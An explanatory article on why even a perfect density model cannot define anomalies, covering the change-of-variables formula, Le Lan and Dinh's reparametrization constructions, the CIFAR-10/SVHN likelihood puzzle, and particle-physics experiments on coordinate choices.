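# Why even a perfect density model cannot define what counts as an anomaly

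## What is a probability density, and why was low density taken as the mark of an anomaly?

Anomaly detection is the search for data points that do not belong with the rest, such as a fraudulent card payment among legitimate ones, a failing pump among working ones, or a picture unlike anything in an image classifier's training data. Many methods in the field use normal data to estimate how probability is distributed over possible inputs. They then flag inputs with low probability density, a quantity that is easy to mistake for a probability.

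### Mass, density and the base measure

When outcomes are separate, each has its own probability, called its probability mass. Each face of a fair die, for example, has a mass of 1/6. For a continuous quantity such as the length of a bolt, the probability of any exact value, such as 10.2 cm to infinitely many decimals, is zero, and only a range of lengths can have a positive probability. The density at a point is the probability of a small range around the point divided by the width of that range, in the limit as the range shrinks. Integrating the density, which means adding up density times width across a range, gives the probability of that range. Orloff and Bloom (2022), in *Continuous Random Variables*, a reading for an MIT course, compare this to a rod of uneven material, which has a density in kilograms per metre at each point but a mass in kilograms only over a stretch.

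Suppose a machine makes bolts whose lengths are evenly distributed between 10.0 and 10.5 cm. The total probability of 1 is spread over half a centimetre, so the density is 2 per centimetre. A density can exceed 1 because it is not a probability. The chance that a bolt is between 10.1 and 10.2 cm long is the density times the width of that range, or 2 × 0.1 = 0.2. The density changes with the unit, to 0.2 per millimetre or 200 per metre, but the chance of a length in that range is still 0.2.

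The density of an image also depends on the scale used to record it. Some programs record a pixel's brightness from 0 to 255, others from 0 to 1. If brightness were continuous and evenly spread, its density would be about 0.004 per grey level on the first scale and 1 per unit on the second. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 in total, so its density is a probability per unit of volume in 3,072 dimensions. Changing from the first scale to the second multiplies that density by 255 to the power 3,072. The factor is the same for every image, so the order from most to least dense stays the same. A change of coordinates that stretches some regions more than others can change the order too.

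The rule for measuring the size of a region is called the base measure. For continuous data, it is usually length, area or volume (Lebesgue measure) in whatever coordinates the data come in. For discrete data, it is usually a count of outcomes, so an outcome's density equals its probability. A distribution assigns probabilities to regions even without a base measure, but it has no density until one is chosen.

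### Many ways to set aside five percent

Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues (2020) observe in *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* that labelled anomalies for training a detector often do not exist, and that those that do exist rarely represent the variety of what could go wrong. Some anomalies, such as uncommon diseases, are rare, and others, such as the breakdown of an industrial machine, are too expensive to stage. Detectors are therefore usually trained only on normal data, or on unlabelled data that their builders assume is mostly normal.

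Le Lan and Dinh (2021), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, describe the problem as dividing all possible inputs into inliers and outliers. The inliers must hold most of the probability of the normal data, say 95%. (The figure is a convention; appliedAI TransferLab's commentary on the paper uses 99%.) The detector will then mistakenly flag the remaining 5% of normal points. This percentage does not measure how many real anomalies the detector will catch.

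The 95% condition doesn't determine the division either, because infinitely many divisions satisfy it. The standard Gaussian, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, has 95% of its mass between −1.96 and 1.96, so one could call the two tails outliers. One could also call only the values above 1.645 outliers, or only those between −0.063 and 0.063, at the peak of the curve, since each of these regions holds 5% of the mass. The band from 1.00 to 1.23 would also work, as would a band that starts at any other point below 1.645 and widens until it holds 5%. All these divisions give the same false alarm rate on normal data.

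Most people would immediately dismiss the band at the peak because they picture anomalies as lying far out. The 95% condition doesn't include that assumption, so something has to be added to it to rule the band out.

### Density scoring

The usual addition is a threshold on the density. Density scoring flags a point x when p(x), the density of the normal data at x, is at or below some number λ, which is set so that a normal point has a 95% chance of having a density above it. In practice, one fits a model to normal examples and sets λ so that about 5% of them fall below it. For the standard Gaussian, λ is about 0.058, the height of the curve at ±1.96, and of all the candidate divisions the rule selects the one that separates the two tails from the middle.

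Among all regions that hold 95% of the probability mass, the region where density exceeds λ is the smallest, which makes it look less arbitrary than the others. Any other region that holds 95% leaves out some points with density above λ and includes some with density at or below λ. The added part must hold as much mass as the part left out. Mass is density times volume, so the added part, where density is lower, needs more volume to hold the same mass, which makes the whole region larger. On the bell curve, the interval from −1.96 to 1.96 has a length of 3.92, while the lopsided interval from −2.33 to 1.75 also holds 95% but has a length of 4.08. Ruff and colleagues base their formal definition of the problem on this property: they look for the smallest region with the required probability and call the rest anomalous. "Smallest" means smallest under the base measure, so the definition of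 an anomaly depends on the choice of how to measure volume.

Later authors credit the rule to Bishop, who published *Novelty Detection and Neural Network Validation* in 1994. Engineers hesitated to rely on neural networks in industry because nobody could show that a trained network would stay reliable in routine use, and one important source of error was input that differed significantly from the training data. Bishop proposed a quantitative measure of that novelty and tested it on the monitoring of oil flow in pipelines. In the same year, Roberts and Tarassenko published *A Probabilistic Resource Allocating Network for Novelty Detection*. They modelled the normal states of a system as a mixture of Gaussians, set a novelty threshold, and used the result to detect epileptic seizures in a medical recording.

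The rule caught on partly because it needs no examples of anomalies. It also gives every point a score, so an operator with time to check only ten points can check the ten with the lowest density. In the simplest case it agrees with common sense, since low density under a Gaussian means being many standard deviations from the mean. *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2018) restates a further argument for Bishop's purpose, that a classifier has probably had few examples to learn from where the density of the training inputs is low, so its output there deserves little trust.

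The word "likelihood" also made it easier to treat low density as the mark of an anomaly. Statisticians use it for quantities like p(x), and Le Lan and Dinh point out how easily people go from the idea of an unlikely event to that of a point with low "likelihood". This is harmless for a die, where p(x) is a probability, but for a continuous quantity p(x) is a probability per unit of volume, and few users of the method justified the unit.

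### Models that can compute a likelihood

For a long time, the practical obstacle was estimating the density. Classical estimators work well for a handful of measurements but poorly for the thousands of numbers in a photograph. Deep generative models seemed to remove this obstacle. A deep generative model is a neural network trained to approximate the distribution behind its training data, so that it can generate new images. Some designs can also compute p(x) for any image. An autoregressive model such as PixelCNN goes through the image in a fixed order, computes the probability of each value given the values before it, and multiplies these probabilities together. A flow such as Glow is an invertible map from images to points of a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian. The density of an image is the density of the point it maps to, corrected for how much the map stretches or shrinks volume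 there. A variational autoencoder (VAE) models each image as generated from a set of hidden variables and gives only an approximation to p(x).

Training adjusts such a model to maximize the average logarithm of p(x) over the training images. With unlimited data, this is equivalent to minimizing the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between the model and the true distribution that is zero only when the two are the same. The ideal result is therefore a perfect density model, whose density equals the true density everywhere. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, note that the field uses "likelihood" for both probabilities, which existing autoregressive models give because they treat pixel values as discrete, and densities, which flows give.

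To test a detector, researchers usually train the model on one dataset, then run it on a mix of held-out images from that dataset, which count as in-distribution, and images from a second dataset, which count as out-of-distribution (OOD). The common measure of success is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. That curve plots the share of anomalies caught against the share of normal points wrongly flagged, as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen anomaly gets a more anomalous score than a randomly chosen normal point (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich, 2018, *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*).

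Suppose three normal points have densities 8, 6 and 3, and two anomalies have densities 5 and 1. The anomaly has the lower density in five of the six possible pairs of one normal point and one anomaly, so the AUROC of density scoring is 5/6, or about 0.83. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and guessing would achieve 0.5. Below 0.5, flagging the points with the highest density would work better than flagging those with the lowest. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so the density and its logarithm give the same result.

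### House numbers that looked more normal than the training data

In October 2018 Nalisnick and colleagues tested the recipe on a case that should have been easy. They trained Glow on CIFAR-10, which contains small colour photographs of animals and vehicles, and then computed likelihoods for SVHN, which contains photographs of house numbers in the same format. No person would confuse the two. They reported the results in bits per dimension, which is the negative base-2 logarithm of an image's likelihood, divided by the 3,072 numbers in the image, so a lower figure means a likelier image. Held-out CIFAR-10 images averaged 3.464 bits and SVHN images averaged 2.389, so on average the model assigned higher likelihood to the house numbers than to new images of the kind it was trained on.

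Over 3,072 dimensions, a difference of about one bit per dimension adds up to about 3,300 bits. On average, then, the model gave images from outside the training distribution a likelihood higher by a factor of about 2 to the power 3,300. The whole histogram of SVHN scores was shifted towards higher likelihood, so a few unusual images did not cause the difference. Stopping training early would not have prevented it, because it was present throughout. PixelCNN and a VAE behaved the same way. So did Glow when it was trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. It gave handwritten digits a higher likelihood (1.833 bits per dimension) than held-out clothing (2.958). However, a Glow trained on the house numbers in SVHN did not give CIFAR-10 images the higher likelihood.

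Within weeks, *WAIC, but Why?* (2018) also reported that generative models trained on CIFAR-10 failed to identify SVHN as out-of-distribution. Hendrycks and colleagues measured an AUROC of 0.158 for PixelCNN++, an improved PixelCNN, on this pair. Given a random SVHN house number and a random CIFAR-10 test image, density scoring rated the house number as more anomalous about 16 times in 100, compared with 50 for random guessing.

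Some detectors can now separate the pair. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022), for instance, reached an AUROC of about 0.95 on it by correcting the raw likelihood. But that result doesn't explain why the raw likelihood failed, and Zhang and colleagues describe two possible reasons. House numbers may really have a high likelihood under the true distribution of CIFAR-10 images, in which case the models were accurate and the threshold rule was at fault. Or they may have a high likelihood only under the models, which would mean that the models learned the distribution badly in just the places that matter for detection.

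If the models were wrong, density scoring should improve as they do, but if the rule was wrong, better models will only apply it more exactly. Experiments with trained networks cannot easily separate these explanations, because nobody knows the true density of photographs. Le Lan and Dinh therefore assumed a perfect density model and asked whether the rule would then work.

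## How can a change of coordinates make a likely point look unlikely?

Le Lan and Dinh presented an argument built on this assumption at a workshop in 2020 and published a longer version in the journal *Entropy* in 2021. The argument uses one piece of mathematics, the ordinary calculus rule for rewriting a density in new coordinates. A single variable is enough to show how this rule can change whether a detector flags a point as an anomaly.

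### The change-of-variables formula

A quantity x with density p(x) can also be recorded as y = f(x), where f is invertible. This means that every y comes from exactly one x, so anyone who knows f can recover x from y. Replacing x with y is called a reparametrization, or change of coordinates.

A short interval of width dx around x holds a probability of p(x) × dx. The map f carries this interval to one around y, whose width is |f′(x)| × dx, where f′(x) is the slope of f at x. (The bars remove the minus sign of a falling function, because a width is positive.) The same data points fall in both intervals, since f only relabels them, so both intervals hold the same probability. If q is the density in the new coordinate, then

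q(y) × |f′(x)| × dx = p(x) × dx, and therefore q(y) = p(x) / |f′(x)|.

Where f stretches the line, the same probability covers more length and the density falls. Where f squeezes the line, the density rises.

With several coordinates, volume takes the place of length, and Papamakarios, Nalisnick and colleagues (2019), in *Normalizing Flows for Probabilistic Modeling and Inference*, explain the general formula in the same way. Near any point, a smooth map behaves almost like a linear one, whose coefficients are the slopes of each new coordinate with respect to each old one. These slopes form a square table, the Jacobian matrix J(x). The absolute value of its determinant, |det J(x)|, is the factor by which the map multiplies the volume of a small region around x, so

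q(f(x)) = p(x) / |det J(x)|.

If the determinant at some point is 3, a square of area 0.0001 there becomes a parallelogram of area 0.0003, and the density drops to a third of its original value.

When one map follows another, their determinants multiply. Flows such as Glow depend on this because they chain many simple maps. A trained flow gives every picture two densities, one in pixel coordinates and one at the matching Gaussian point, and the two may rank pictures differently.

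### A worked example: a bell curve and its exponential

Let Z be a standard Gaussian variable, and let X = exp(Z). One person records X and another records its natural logarithm, Z. Both people have the same information.

The slope of the exponential function at z is exp(z), which is x itself, so the density of X is the density of Z divided by x. At z = 0, the density of Z is 0.399 and x = 1, so the density of X is also 0.399. At z = −1, the density of Z is only 0.242, but x = 0.368, so the map squeezes the neighbourhood of this point to little more than a third of its width. The density of X there is 0.242 / 0.368 = 0.658. The point z = −1 therefore has a lower density than z = 0 in Z but a higher density in X.

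The interval from z = −1.05 to z = −0.95 holds 2.42% of the probability. In X the same interval runs from 0.350 to 0.387, a width of 0.0368. Dividing the probability by the width gives a density of 0.0242 / 0.0368 = 0.658, the same value the formula gives.

| z | x = exp(z) | Density in Z | Density in X |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.399 |
| −1 | 0.368 | 0.242 | 0.658 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.399 | 0.399 |
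| 1 | 2.718 | 0.242 | 0.089 |
| 2 | 7.389 | 0.054 | 0.007 |

The point z = −1 has the highest density in X. Density scoring on Z flags z = −2 because it lies just beyond the cut-off of −1.96. In X, however, that point is exactly as dense as z = 0, the peak of the original bell curve.

Suppose the threshold in each coordinate is set so that density scoring flags 5% of normal data. On Z it flags the two tails, as before. On X it flags values above about 5.19 or below about 0.026, which correspond to z above 1.65 or below −3.65. Nearly all the false alarms on X come from high values, so the rule is almost the same as the lopsided one that flags only z above 1.645. A reading of z = −3, three standard deviations below the mean, is therefore flagged only on Z, while z = 1.8 is flagged only on X. The detectors disagree on these readings even though both use the exact density and have the same false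 alarm rate.

Physicists who use machine learning to look for unknown particles face the same problem. Amram, Letizia and Kuusela (2026), in *Model-Agnostic Signal Discovery with Machine Learning*, call it an inherent limitation of all methods that define anomalies as regions of low density. In their example, one coordinate is the square of the other. Suppose a positive quantity y has density exp(−y), which is highest at zero. Its square root z has density 2z × exp(−z²), which falls to zero as z approaches zero and peaks near 0.71. Outcomes close to zero therefore have the highest density in y and some of the lowest in z. The kinetic energy of a slow particle is proportional to the square of its speed, so an experimenter might choose between two such coordinates without suspecting that the choice matters. Amram and colleagues conclude that this kind of search will miss any signal outside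 the low-density regions of the chosen representation.

### Why linear maps keep the ranking

Suppose point a has a higher density than point b. By the formula, b ends up with a higher density than a if the map stretches the neighbourhood of a more than that of b by a factor greater than the ratio of their original densities. In the exponential example, the density at z = 0 was 1.65 times the density at z = −1, but the map stretched the neighbourhood of 0 2.72 times as much, so the point at z = −1 ended up with the higher density.

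A linear map has the same slopes everywhere, so its determinant is constant. Converting Celsius to Fahrenheit divides every density by 1.8, and replacing two exam marks with their sum and difference divides every density by 2. Adding a constant or rotating the axes doesn't change densities. All these changes preserve the ratio between any two densities, so density scoring with a fixed false alarm rate flags the same points. For the same reason, recording brightness from 0 to 1 instead of 0 to 255 doesn't change which points are flagged.

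A nonlinear map can change how points rank by density, but not all nonlinear maps do. If a function of one variable symmetrically stretches the tails of the bell curve more than the middle, the density in the tails drops further relative to the middle, and the ranking stays the same. In two or more dimensions, some nonlinear maps preserve volume, so they also preserve the ranking. For example, the map from (x₁, x₂) to (x₁, x₂ + x₁²) slides each vertical line up by x₁², which bends horizontal lines into parabolas but keeps every area the same.

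Buchholz, Besserve and Schölkopf (2022), in *Function Classes for Identifiable Nonlinear Independent Component Analysis*, compare such volume-preserving maps to stirring an incompressible fluid. Stirring can move a point almost anywhere, but they note that the densest point before the map must land on the densest point after it. By the formula, every other point keeps its density too. So bending space doesn't change how points rank by density, but stretching some regions more than others can.

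Even a change to ordinary polar coordinates can make a likely point look unlikely. Le Lan and Dinh take a standard Gaussian in three dimensions and describe each point by its distance r from the centre and two angles, instead of by three perpendicular coordinates. This multiplies the density by r² × sin φ, where φ is the angle between the point's direction and a chosen axis. The density at the centre, which was the highest, becomes zero, and the peak moves out to a distance of about 1.41.

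The density in the new coordinates also depends on a point's angle from the axis. Two points equally far from the centre have the same density in the original coordinates. If one lies at right angles to the axis and the other 5 degrees from it, the density at the first is more than eleven times the density at the second in the new coordinates. The Gaussian has no preferred direction, so this difference comes entirely from the choice of axis.

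People use the maps in these examples for reasons other than distorting the ranking. Le Lan and Dinh then asked how much a map designed to distort the ranking could change it.

### Coordinates in which every point has the same density

Their opening construction removes the density ranking altogether. In one dimension, it replaces each value x with the cumulative distribution function F(x), the probability of a value at or below x. This is the percentile of x written as a fraction. On the bell curve, −1.96 becomes 0.025, 0 becomes 0.5, and 4 becomes 0.99997. A tenth of the data always lies below the tenth percentile, another tenth between the tenth and the twentieth, and so on, so percentiles spread evenly from 0 to 1 whatever the original distribution. The new density is the old density p(x) divided by the slope of F at x, which is also p(x), so it equals 1 everywhere.

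For data with several coordinates, Le Lan and Dinh use the Knothe–Rosenblatt rearrangement. It replaces the first coordinate with its percentile, the second with its percentile among points that share the same first coordinate, the third with its percentile among points that share the first two, and so on. For people described by height and weight, the new coordinates are a person's height percentile and their weight percentile among people of exactly that height. A very tall and extremely thin person might be at (0.98, 0.01). The density there is 1, the same as at (0.5, 0.5), where a person has the median height and the median weight for that height.

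Papamakarios and colleagues give the proof step by step:

1. Each new coordinate depends only on the old coordinate in the same place and those before it, so all entries of the Jacobian matrix above the diagonal are zero. The determinant of such a matrix is the product of the entries on its diagonal.
2. The entry for coordinate i is the slope of a conditional percentile, which is the density of xᵢ given the coordinates before it.
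3. The product of these conditional densities is the joint density p(x), by the chain rule of probability. For height and weight, this means the density of the height times the density of the weight given that height.
4. The determinant is therefore p(x), and the new density is p(x) / p(x) = 1 at every point of a cube with sides of length 1.

For this construction, Le Lan and Dinh assume that the density is strictly positive on a convex support, which means that the straight line between any two points of the support stays inside it. If the support had a gap along such a line, F would be flat across the gap and map every point in it to the same number, so F would not be invertible. Papamakarios and colleagues also require the conditional percentiles to be differentiable, so that the slopes used in the proof exist.

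In the cube, every point has density 1, so density scoring cannot rank the points. A threshold below 1 flags none of them and a threshold of 1 or more flags all of them, so no threshold flags 5%. Yet the points are the same ones as before, and the map to the cube has an inverse.

appliedAI TransferLab illustrates the situation with some unlucky scientists. They know that the state of a certain particle lies between 0 and 1, and that its density is even except in one interval, where it is half as high as elsewhere. They want to find that interval. Unfortunately their instrument cannot measure a state. It can only compare two particles and report which has the higher one. So they compare each particle with many others and record the fraction that came out lower, which is its percentile.

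Suppose the range is divided into ten equal candidate intervals. The sparse one holds about 5.3% of the particles, and each of the others about 10.5%. On the percentile scale, the sparse interval is about half as wide as each of the others, and every interval has a density of 1. The recorded numbers spread evenly from 0 to 1 whichever interval is sparse, so no amount of data will reveal which one it is. The map from states to percentiles has an inverse, but the scientists would need to know the original density to compute it.

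Two such maps can be combined to turn almost any distribution into any other. The first takes the starting distribution to the uniform cube, and the inverse of the second takes the cube to the target. For example, they can turn a distribution with two equal humps into a bell curve. The original median lies in the valley between the humps, where few data points fall, and the combined map sends it to the median of the bell curve, where the density is highest.

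### Coordinates that give each point a chosen density

Le Lan and Dinh's Proposition 1 shows that a change of coordinates can do more than make all the densities equal. If the true density p is positive on a convex support, and s(x) is any continuous score that never falls below some fixed positive number, then a continuous, invertible map can give each point x a new density of s(x).

The map changes only the last coordinate, replacing it with the integral of p/s along that axis from zero to the point. This stretches the axis by the factor p/s at each point. The Jacobian matrix again has zeros above the diagonal, and its diagonal entries are all 1 except the last, which is p/s, so its determinant is p/s. Dividing p by this determinant gives the new density, s, which completes the proof.

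A uniform density on the interval from 0 to 1 shows the mechanism. Suppose someone wants points in the left half to have density 0.5 and points in the right half to have density 2. The stretching factor p/s is 1/0.5 = 2 on the left and 1/2 = 0.5 on the right. The left half had a length of 0.5 and now has a length of 1, while the right half shrinks from 0.5 to 0.25. Each half still holds half of the probability. Spread over a length of 1, that gives a density of 0.5, and packed into a length of 0.25 it gives a density of 2. (The theorem asks for a continuous score, so strictly speaking the jump in the middle should be a steep ramp. This changes almost nothing.)

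The whole interval has grown in length from 1 to 1.25. The scores s can be nearly anything, even though a density must integrate to 1, because the size of the new space changes with s to keep the total at 1.

The conditions keep the stretching bounded. If s could approach zero, p/s could grow without limit and the integral might be infinite. If p were zero along some stretch of the axis, the map would collapse that stretch to a point. Because the support is convex, any line parallel to the last axis that crosses it does so in a single interval.

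The same recipe can give the peak of the bell curve the lowest density. Let the score of each point be 1 divided by its original density. This is allowed because the bell curve never rises above 0.399, so the score never falls below about 2.5. The stretching factor p/s is then the square of the original density, which is so small in the tails that the map fits the whole infinite line into an interval of length 0.28. The new density is lowest at z = 0, where it is 2.5, and rises towards both ends, reaching about 226 at z = 3 and z = −3. Even with a perfect density model, density scoring at the 5% level now flags the points with z between −0.063 and 0.063 and passes everything else. Most people would immediately dismiss this band at the peak as a choice of anomalies.

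Le Lan and Dinh describe a similar way to make density scoring fail for data of any dimension. Whatever the true inliers and outliers are, they choose a ball among the inliers that holds less than half of the probability, then give every point inside it a score of 0.1 and every point outside it a score of 1. Density scoring now flags the ball, which contains only normal points, and passes every true anomaly.

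The same construction can also give coordinates in which density scoring is always right, if the chosen score is low on the anomalies and high elsewhere. But building those coordinates requires knowing p/s, and therefore which points are anomalies, which would make the detector unnecessary.

For a small colour image stored as 3,072 numbers, the map would change only the last number, by an amount that depends on all the others.

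### Swapping two points while the distribution stays the same

Requiring the data to follow a standard distribution does not solve the problem. Many methods learn a representation in which the data follow a distribution chosen in advance, usually a standard Gaussian, whose centre and tails are well understood. This requirement rules out most of the maps from Proposition 1, because they change the shape of the distribution. But Proposition 2 shows that for any two points in the interior of the support, there is a continuous, invertible map that swaps them and leaves the overall distribution unchanged. The proposition assumes at least two dimensions and, as before, a strictly positive density on a convex support.

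The central idea is to take points spread evenly over a disc and turn each thin ring around the centre by its own angle, much like stirring a cup of coffee. A ring at distance r₀ makes a half-turn, rings further out turn less, and those at distance r₁ or more stay still. With r₀ = 1 and r₁ = 2, for instance, the ring at distance 1 turns by 180 degrees, the ring at 1.5 by 90 degrees, and the ring at 2 not at all. Two points on opposite sides of the ring at distance 1 swap places. Each ring keeps its area and its points stay evenly spread along it, so the points are still spread evenly over the whole disc.

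Researchers knew this trick from a different problem, recovering hidden causes from mixed signals. Buchholz and colleagues state it for any number of dimensions. *On Pitfalls of Identifiability in Unsupervised Learning* (2022) gives a short formula for the square, which treats each point inside a circle as a complex number and multiplies it by a rotation whose angle depends on the point's distance from the centre. In both works, the points are spread as evenly after the move as before, so their distribution doesn't reveal that they moved.

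Most data are not evenly spread, so Le Lan and Dinh prepare the ground before they rotate and restore it afterwards. The steps are as follows:

1. Apply the Knothe–Rosenblatt map. The data now fill a cube evenly, and the two chosen points lie somewhere inside it.
2. Take the midpoint between them as the centre of rotation. The rotation needs a ball around this centre that contains both points, and such a ball may stick out of the cube. To make room, stretch the cube in the directions perpendicular to the line that joins the points. This is a linear map, so the data remain evenly spread.
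3. Rotate by an angle that depends on the distance from the centre, so that the two points change places.
4. Undo the stretch, then undo the Knothe–Rosenblatt map. The data return to their original distribution, with the two points exchanged.

In a standard two-dimensional Gaussian, the density at the centre, (0, 0), is 90 times the density at (3, 0). A threshold that flags 5% of the data flags points more than about 2.45 from the centre, so it flags a point at (3, 0) and passes one at the centre. The percentile map sends the centre to (0.5, 0.5) and the other point to (0.9987, 0.5), which is so close to the edge of the square that the stretch in step 2 is necessary. If the rotation extends 0.001 beyond each point, the region that moves is a thin ellipse with an area of about 0.0008, so fewer than one data point in a thousand changes position. Afterwards the cloud is still a standard Gaussian,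 but the two observations have swapped places, so the detector flags the one that started at the centre and passes the other.

A test of whether the data follow a standard Gaussian would give the same result before and after the swap, and so would any average over the distribution, including the average log-density. Two people can therefore describe the same data by a perfect Gaussian, agree on every property of that Gaussian, and still disagree about which observation is the unusual one.

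In the original coordinates, the final map compresses some regions and expands others in just the proportions that keep the overall distribution unchanged. If it preserved volume, it could only move each point to a place with the same density. The map needs at least two dimensions because points on a line cannot move past each other. The only continuous, invertible maps of a line that leave a distribution unchanged are the one that does nothing and the one that reverses the percentiles. Reversal swaps the 10th percentile with the 90th, so neither map can swap the 10th with the 50th.

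### How far the constructions reach

All three constructions start from the true density. The Knothe–Rosenblatt map consists of the conditional percentiles of the true distribution, the map in Proposition 1 has p in its formula, and the swap in Proposition 2 uses the Knothe–Rosenblatt map twice. Nobody can apply these maps exactly to photographs without the true density of photographs. Shell No5's blog post on the paper, *Anomaly Detection and Invertible Reparameterizations*, describes the arbitrary-score map as possible but impractical. Le Lan and Dinh say that, to their knowledge, people rarely design input features to confuse density-based methods.

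They warn that bad actors could use the proof of Proposition 1 to manipulate a detector without changing its model. An attacker would need a good estimate of the density and control over how the system records its inputs. Anyone with that much control could probably do damage in simpler ways.

The theorems also apply only to continuous data. Renaming the faces of a die does not change their probabilities, and relabeling images made of whole-number pixel values does not change the probabilities PixelCNN assigns to them. Le Lan and Dinh accept that their constructions do not carry over directly to discrete data, but they argue that a similar freedom exists in the choice of categories, since someone has to decide which inputs count as the same outcome.

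The theorems rule out a general guarantee that a perfect density model will detect anomalies. The model in every example above was already perfect, so more data or a larger network could not have improved the results. The theorems do not show whether the threshold rule or the model was at fault in Glow's test with house numbers.

The size of the required distortion depends on how many coordinates share it. Glow's average gap between house numbers and CIFAR-10 images was about 3,300 bits. To cancel that gap through a single coordinate, as in Proposition 1, a map would have to stretch the coordinate 2 to the power 3,300 times as much around a house number as around a CIFAR-10 image. The usual number format on a computer stops near 2 to the power 1,024, so such a map could not be computed in practice. If the stretching is spread evenly across all 3,072 coordinates, each needs to stretch only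 about 2.1 times as much around a typical house number as around a typical CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary brightness or contrast adjustment can stretch dark values several times as much as bright ones, and it requires no knowledge of the density.

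## How much does the choice of coordinates matter on real data?

Le Lan and Dinh designed most of their maps to defeat density scoring, so an ordinary choice of coordinates, such as taking a logarithm, might do much less harm. Particle physicists who search collision data for unusual events have measured the effect of ordinary choices. In *Anomaly Detection under Coordinate Transformations*, Kasieczka, Mastandrea and colleagues (2022) ran three kinds of anomaly detector on the same data in different coordinates. They used artificial data whose density has a simple formula, then simulated collisions.

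### Two overlapping clouds in three coordinate systems

Each artificial point has two coordinates. For normal points, which physicists call background, both coordinates follow a standard Gaussian with mean 0. For anomalies, called signal, both follow a Gaussian with mean 1 and the same spread. The two groups form round clouds that overlap heavily.

Kasieczka and colleagues changed the coordinates in two ways. The first replaced each value with its percentile in the background distribution. The second replaced each value x with tanh(x + 2), an S-shaped function that squeezes all real numbers into the interval between −1 and 1.

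Two of the detectors learned from background alone. One was an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each point (here to a single number) and then reconstructs the original from it. Its anomaly score was the squared reconstruction error. The other was a normalizing flow, which scored points by their density. The third detector was a weakly supervised classifier, which learned to distinguish a sample of pure background from a mixture that contained 10% signal, without labels for which points in the mixture were signal. Its score was the odds that a point came from the mixture.

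In the original coordinates, the autoencoder and the flow performed reasonably well. After the percentile map, both failed to find the signal. After the tanh map, they did worse than guessing because they tended to flag background rather than signal. The classifier performed equally well in all three coordinate systems.

Better training could not have fixed the flow's results, because even a perfect density model's AUROC depends on the coordinates. In the original coordinates, density falls with distance from the centre, and a random anomaly lies further out than a random normal point 70% of the time, so a perfect model has an AUROC of 0.70. After the percentile map, every point has density 1, so the AUROC is exactly 0.50. After the tanh map, it is about 0.18. That map compresses the line about seven times as much around x = 1, the centre of the signal, as around x = 0, the centre of the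 background, so the density of normal data along each coordinate becomes 24.5 at x = 1 and 5.6 at x = 0.

Changing coordinates doesn't affect the classifier, because its score depends on the ratio of two densities at the same point, and the stretching factor cancels. The best possible score of this kind has an AUROC of 0.84 on these data in any coordinates. But the classifier needs a sample that contains anomalies, and it works best when they are fairly common. Kasieczka and colleagues note that methods trained on background alone depend much less on how common the anomalies are, and they recommend keeping both kinds of method.

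### Jet masses and their logarithms

The simulated collisions came from the LHC Olympics, a challenge for comparing methods of anomaly detection. In background events, known processes produce two jets, which are narrow sprays of particles. In signal events, a hypothetical 3.5 TeV particle decays into two lighter ones, with masses of 500 and 100 GeV, and each produces a jet. The masses of the two jets therefore help distinguish signal from background. These masses vary over a wide range, so physicists often replace them with their logarithms before training a model.

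The change-of-variables formula gives the density in logarithms as the density in masses multiplied by both masses. That multiplier is 10 times as large for an event with jet masses of 500 and 100 GeV as for one with jet masses of 100 and 50 GeV. If the heavier event has a fifth of the lighter one's density in masses, it has twice the lighter one's density in logarithms.

Kasieczka and colleagues used flows to estimate the density of background events in both coordinate systems, then selected the 1% of events with the lowest density in each. The two selections agreed on only about 20% of events, even though both came from the same collisions, described by the same two quantities.

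Flagging the 1% of events with the lowest density, instead of every event below a fixed density, did not remove the problem, because taking the logarithm changes which events are in that 1%. By contrast, a rule that flags the largest 1% of values of a single quantity would flag the same events after taking the logarithm, because the largest masses also have the largest logarithms.

Kasieczka and colleagues also measured how well each detector separated signal from background:

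| Detector | AUROC with masses | AUROC with logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Normalizing flow | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Autoencoder | 0.71 | 0.36 |
| Weakly supervised classifier | 0.93 | 0.94 |

The flow became less effective, and the autoencoder became worse than guessing. Physicists care most about whether a selection makes a signal stand out from random fluctuations in the background. They usually measure this by dividing the share of signal kept by the square root of the share of background kept, which gives 1 if they keep everything. The flow's best value fell from 1.65 to 1.42 and the autoencoder's from 1.34 to 1.00, so no threshold on the autoencoder's score was better than keeping every event.

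Another common choice of coordinates had a similar but smaller effect. Physicists describe the internal structure of a jet with two numbers, τ₁ and τ₂, and some replace τ₂ with the ratio τ₂/τ₁, which multiplies the density by τ₁.

The true density of these events is unknown, unlike in the Gaussian test, so some of the disagreement may come from imperfect flows. Even two flows trained separately on the same coordinates would not select exactly the same 1%. But training noise alone is unlikely to explain an overlap as low as 20%, given how much the formula changes the densities. To isolate the effect of the coordinates, one could train a single flow on the masses and multiply its density by both masses to get the density in their logarithms.

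Kasieczka and colleagues conclude that no coordinate system is best in advance. The best one depends on the kind of signal and the algorithm, so they advise physicists to try several when they work out how sensitive a search is.

### A picture with white specks on black

Le Lan and Dinh constructed an example, a colour picture of 125 by 125 pixels, in which density scores don't match what people would see as unusual. Nearly all pixels are close to black, with their three colour values chosen at random between 0 and 10. About one pixel in a thousand is white, with values between 255 and 256, and one in ten thousand is dark grey, with values between 10 and 11. A typical picture has about 16 white pixels and one or two grey ones. Most viewers would notice the white pixels but not the grey ones.

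The black pixels are spread over a cube with sides of length 10 and a volume of 1,000, so their density is about 0.001. The white pixels hold only a thousandth of the probability, but in a cube with a volume of 1, so their density is also about 0.001. The density of the grey pixels is 0.0001. A threshold between these two values flags the grey pixels and passes the white ones, even with a perfect density model. (The paper prints the weight of the white pixels as 1001 to the power −3, or about one in a billion. The equal densities it reports require a weight of 1/1001, and with the printed weight the picture would almost certainly contain no white pixels at all.)

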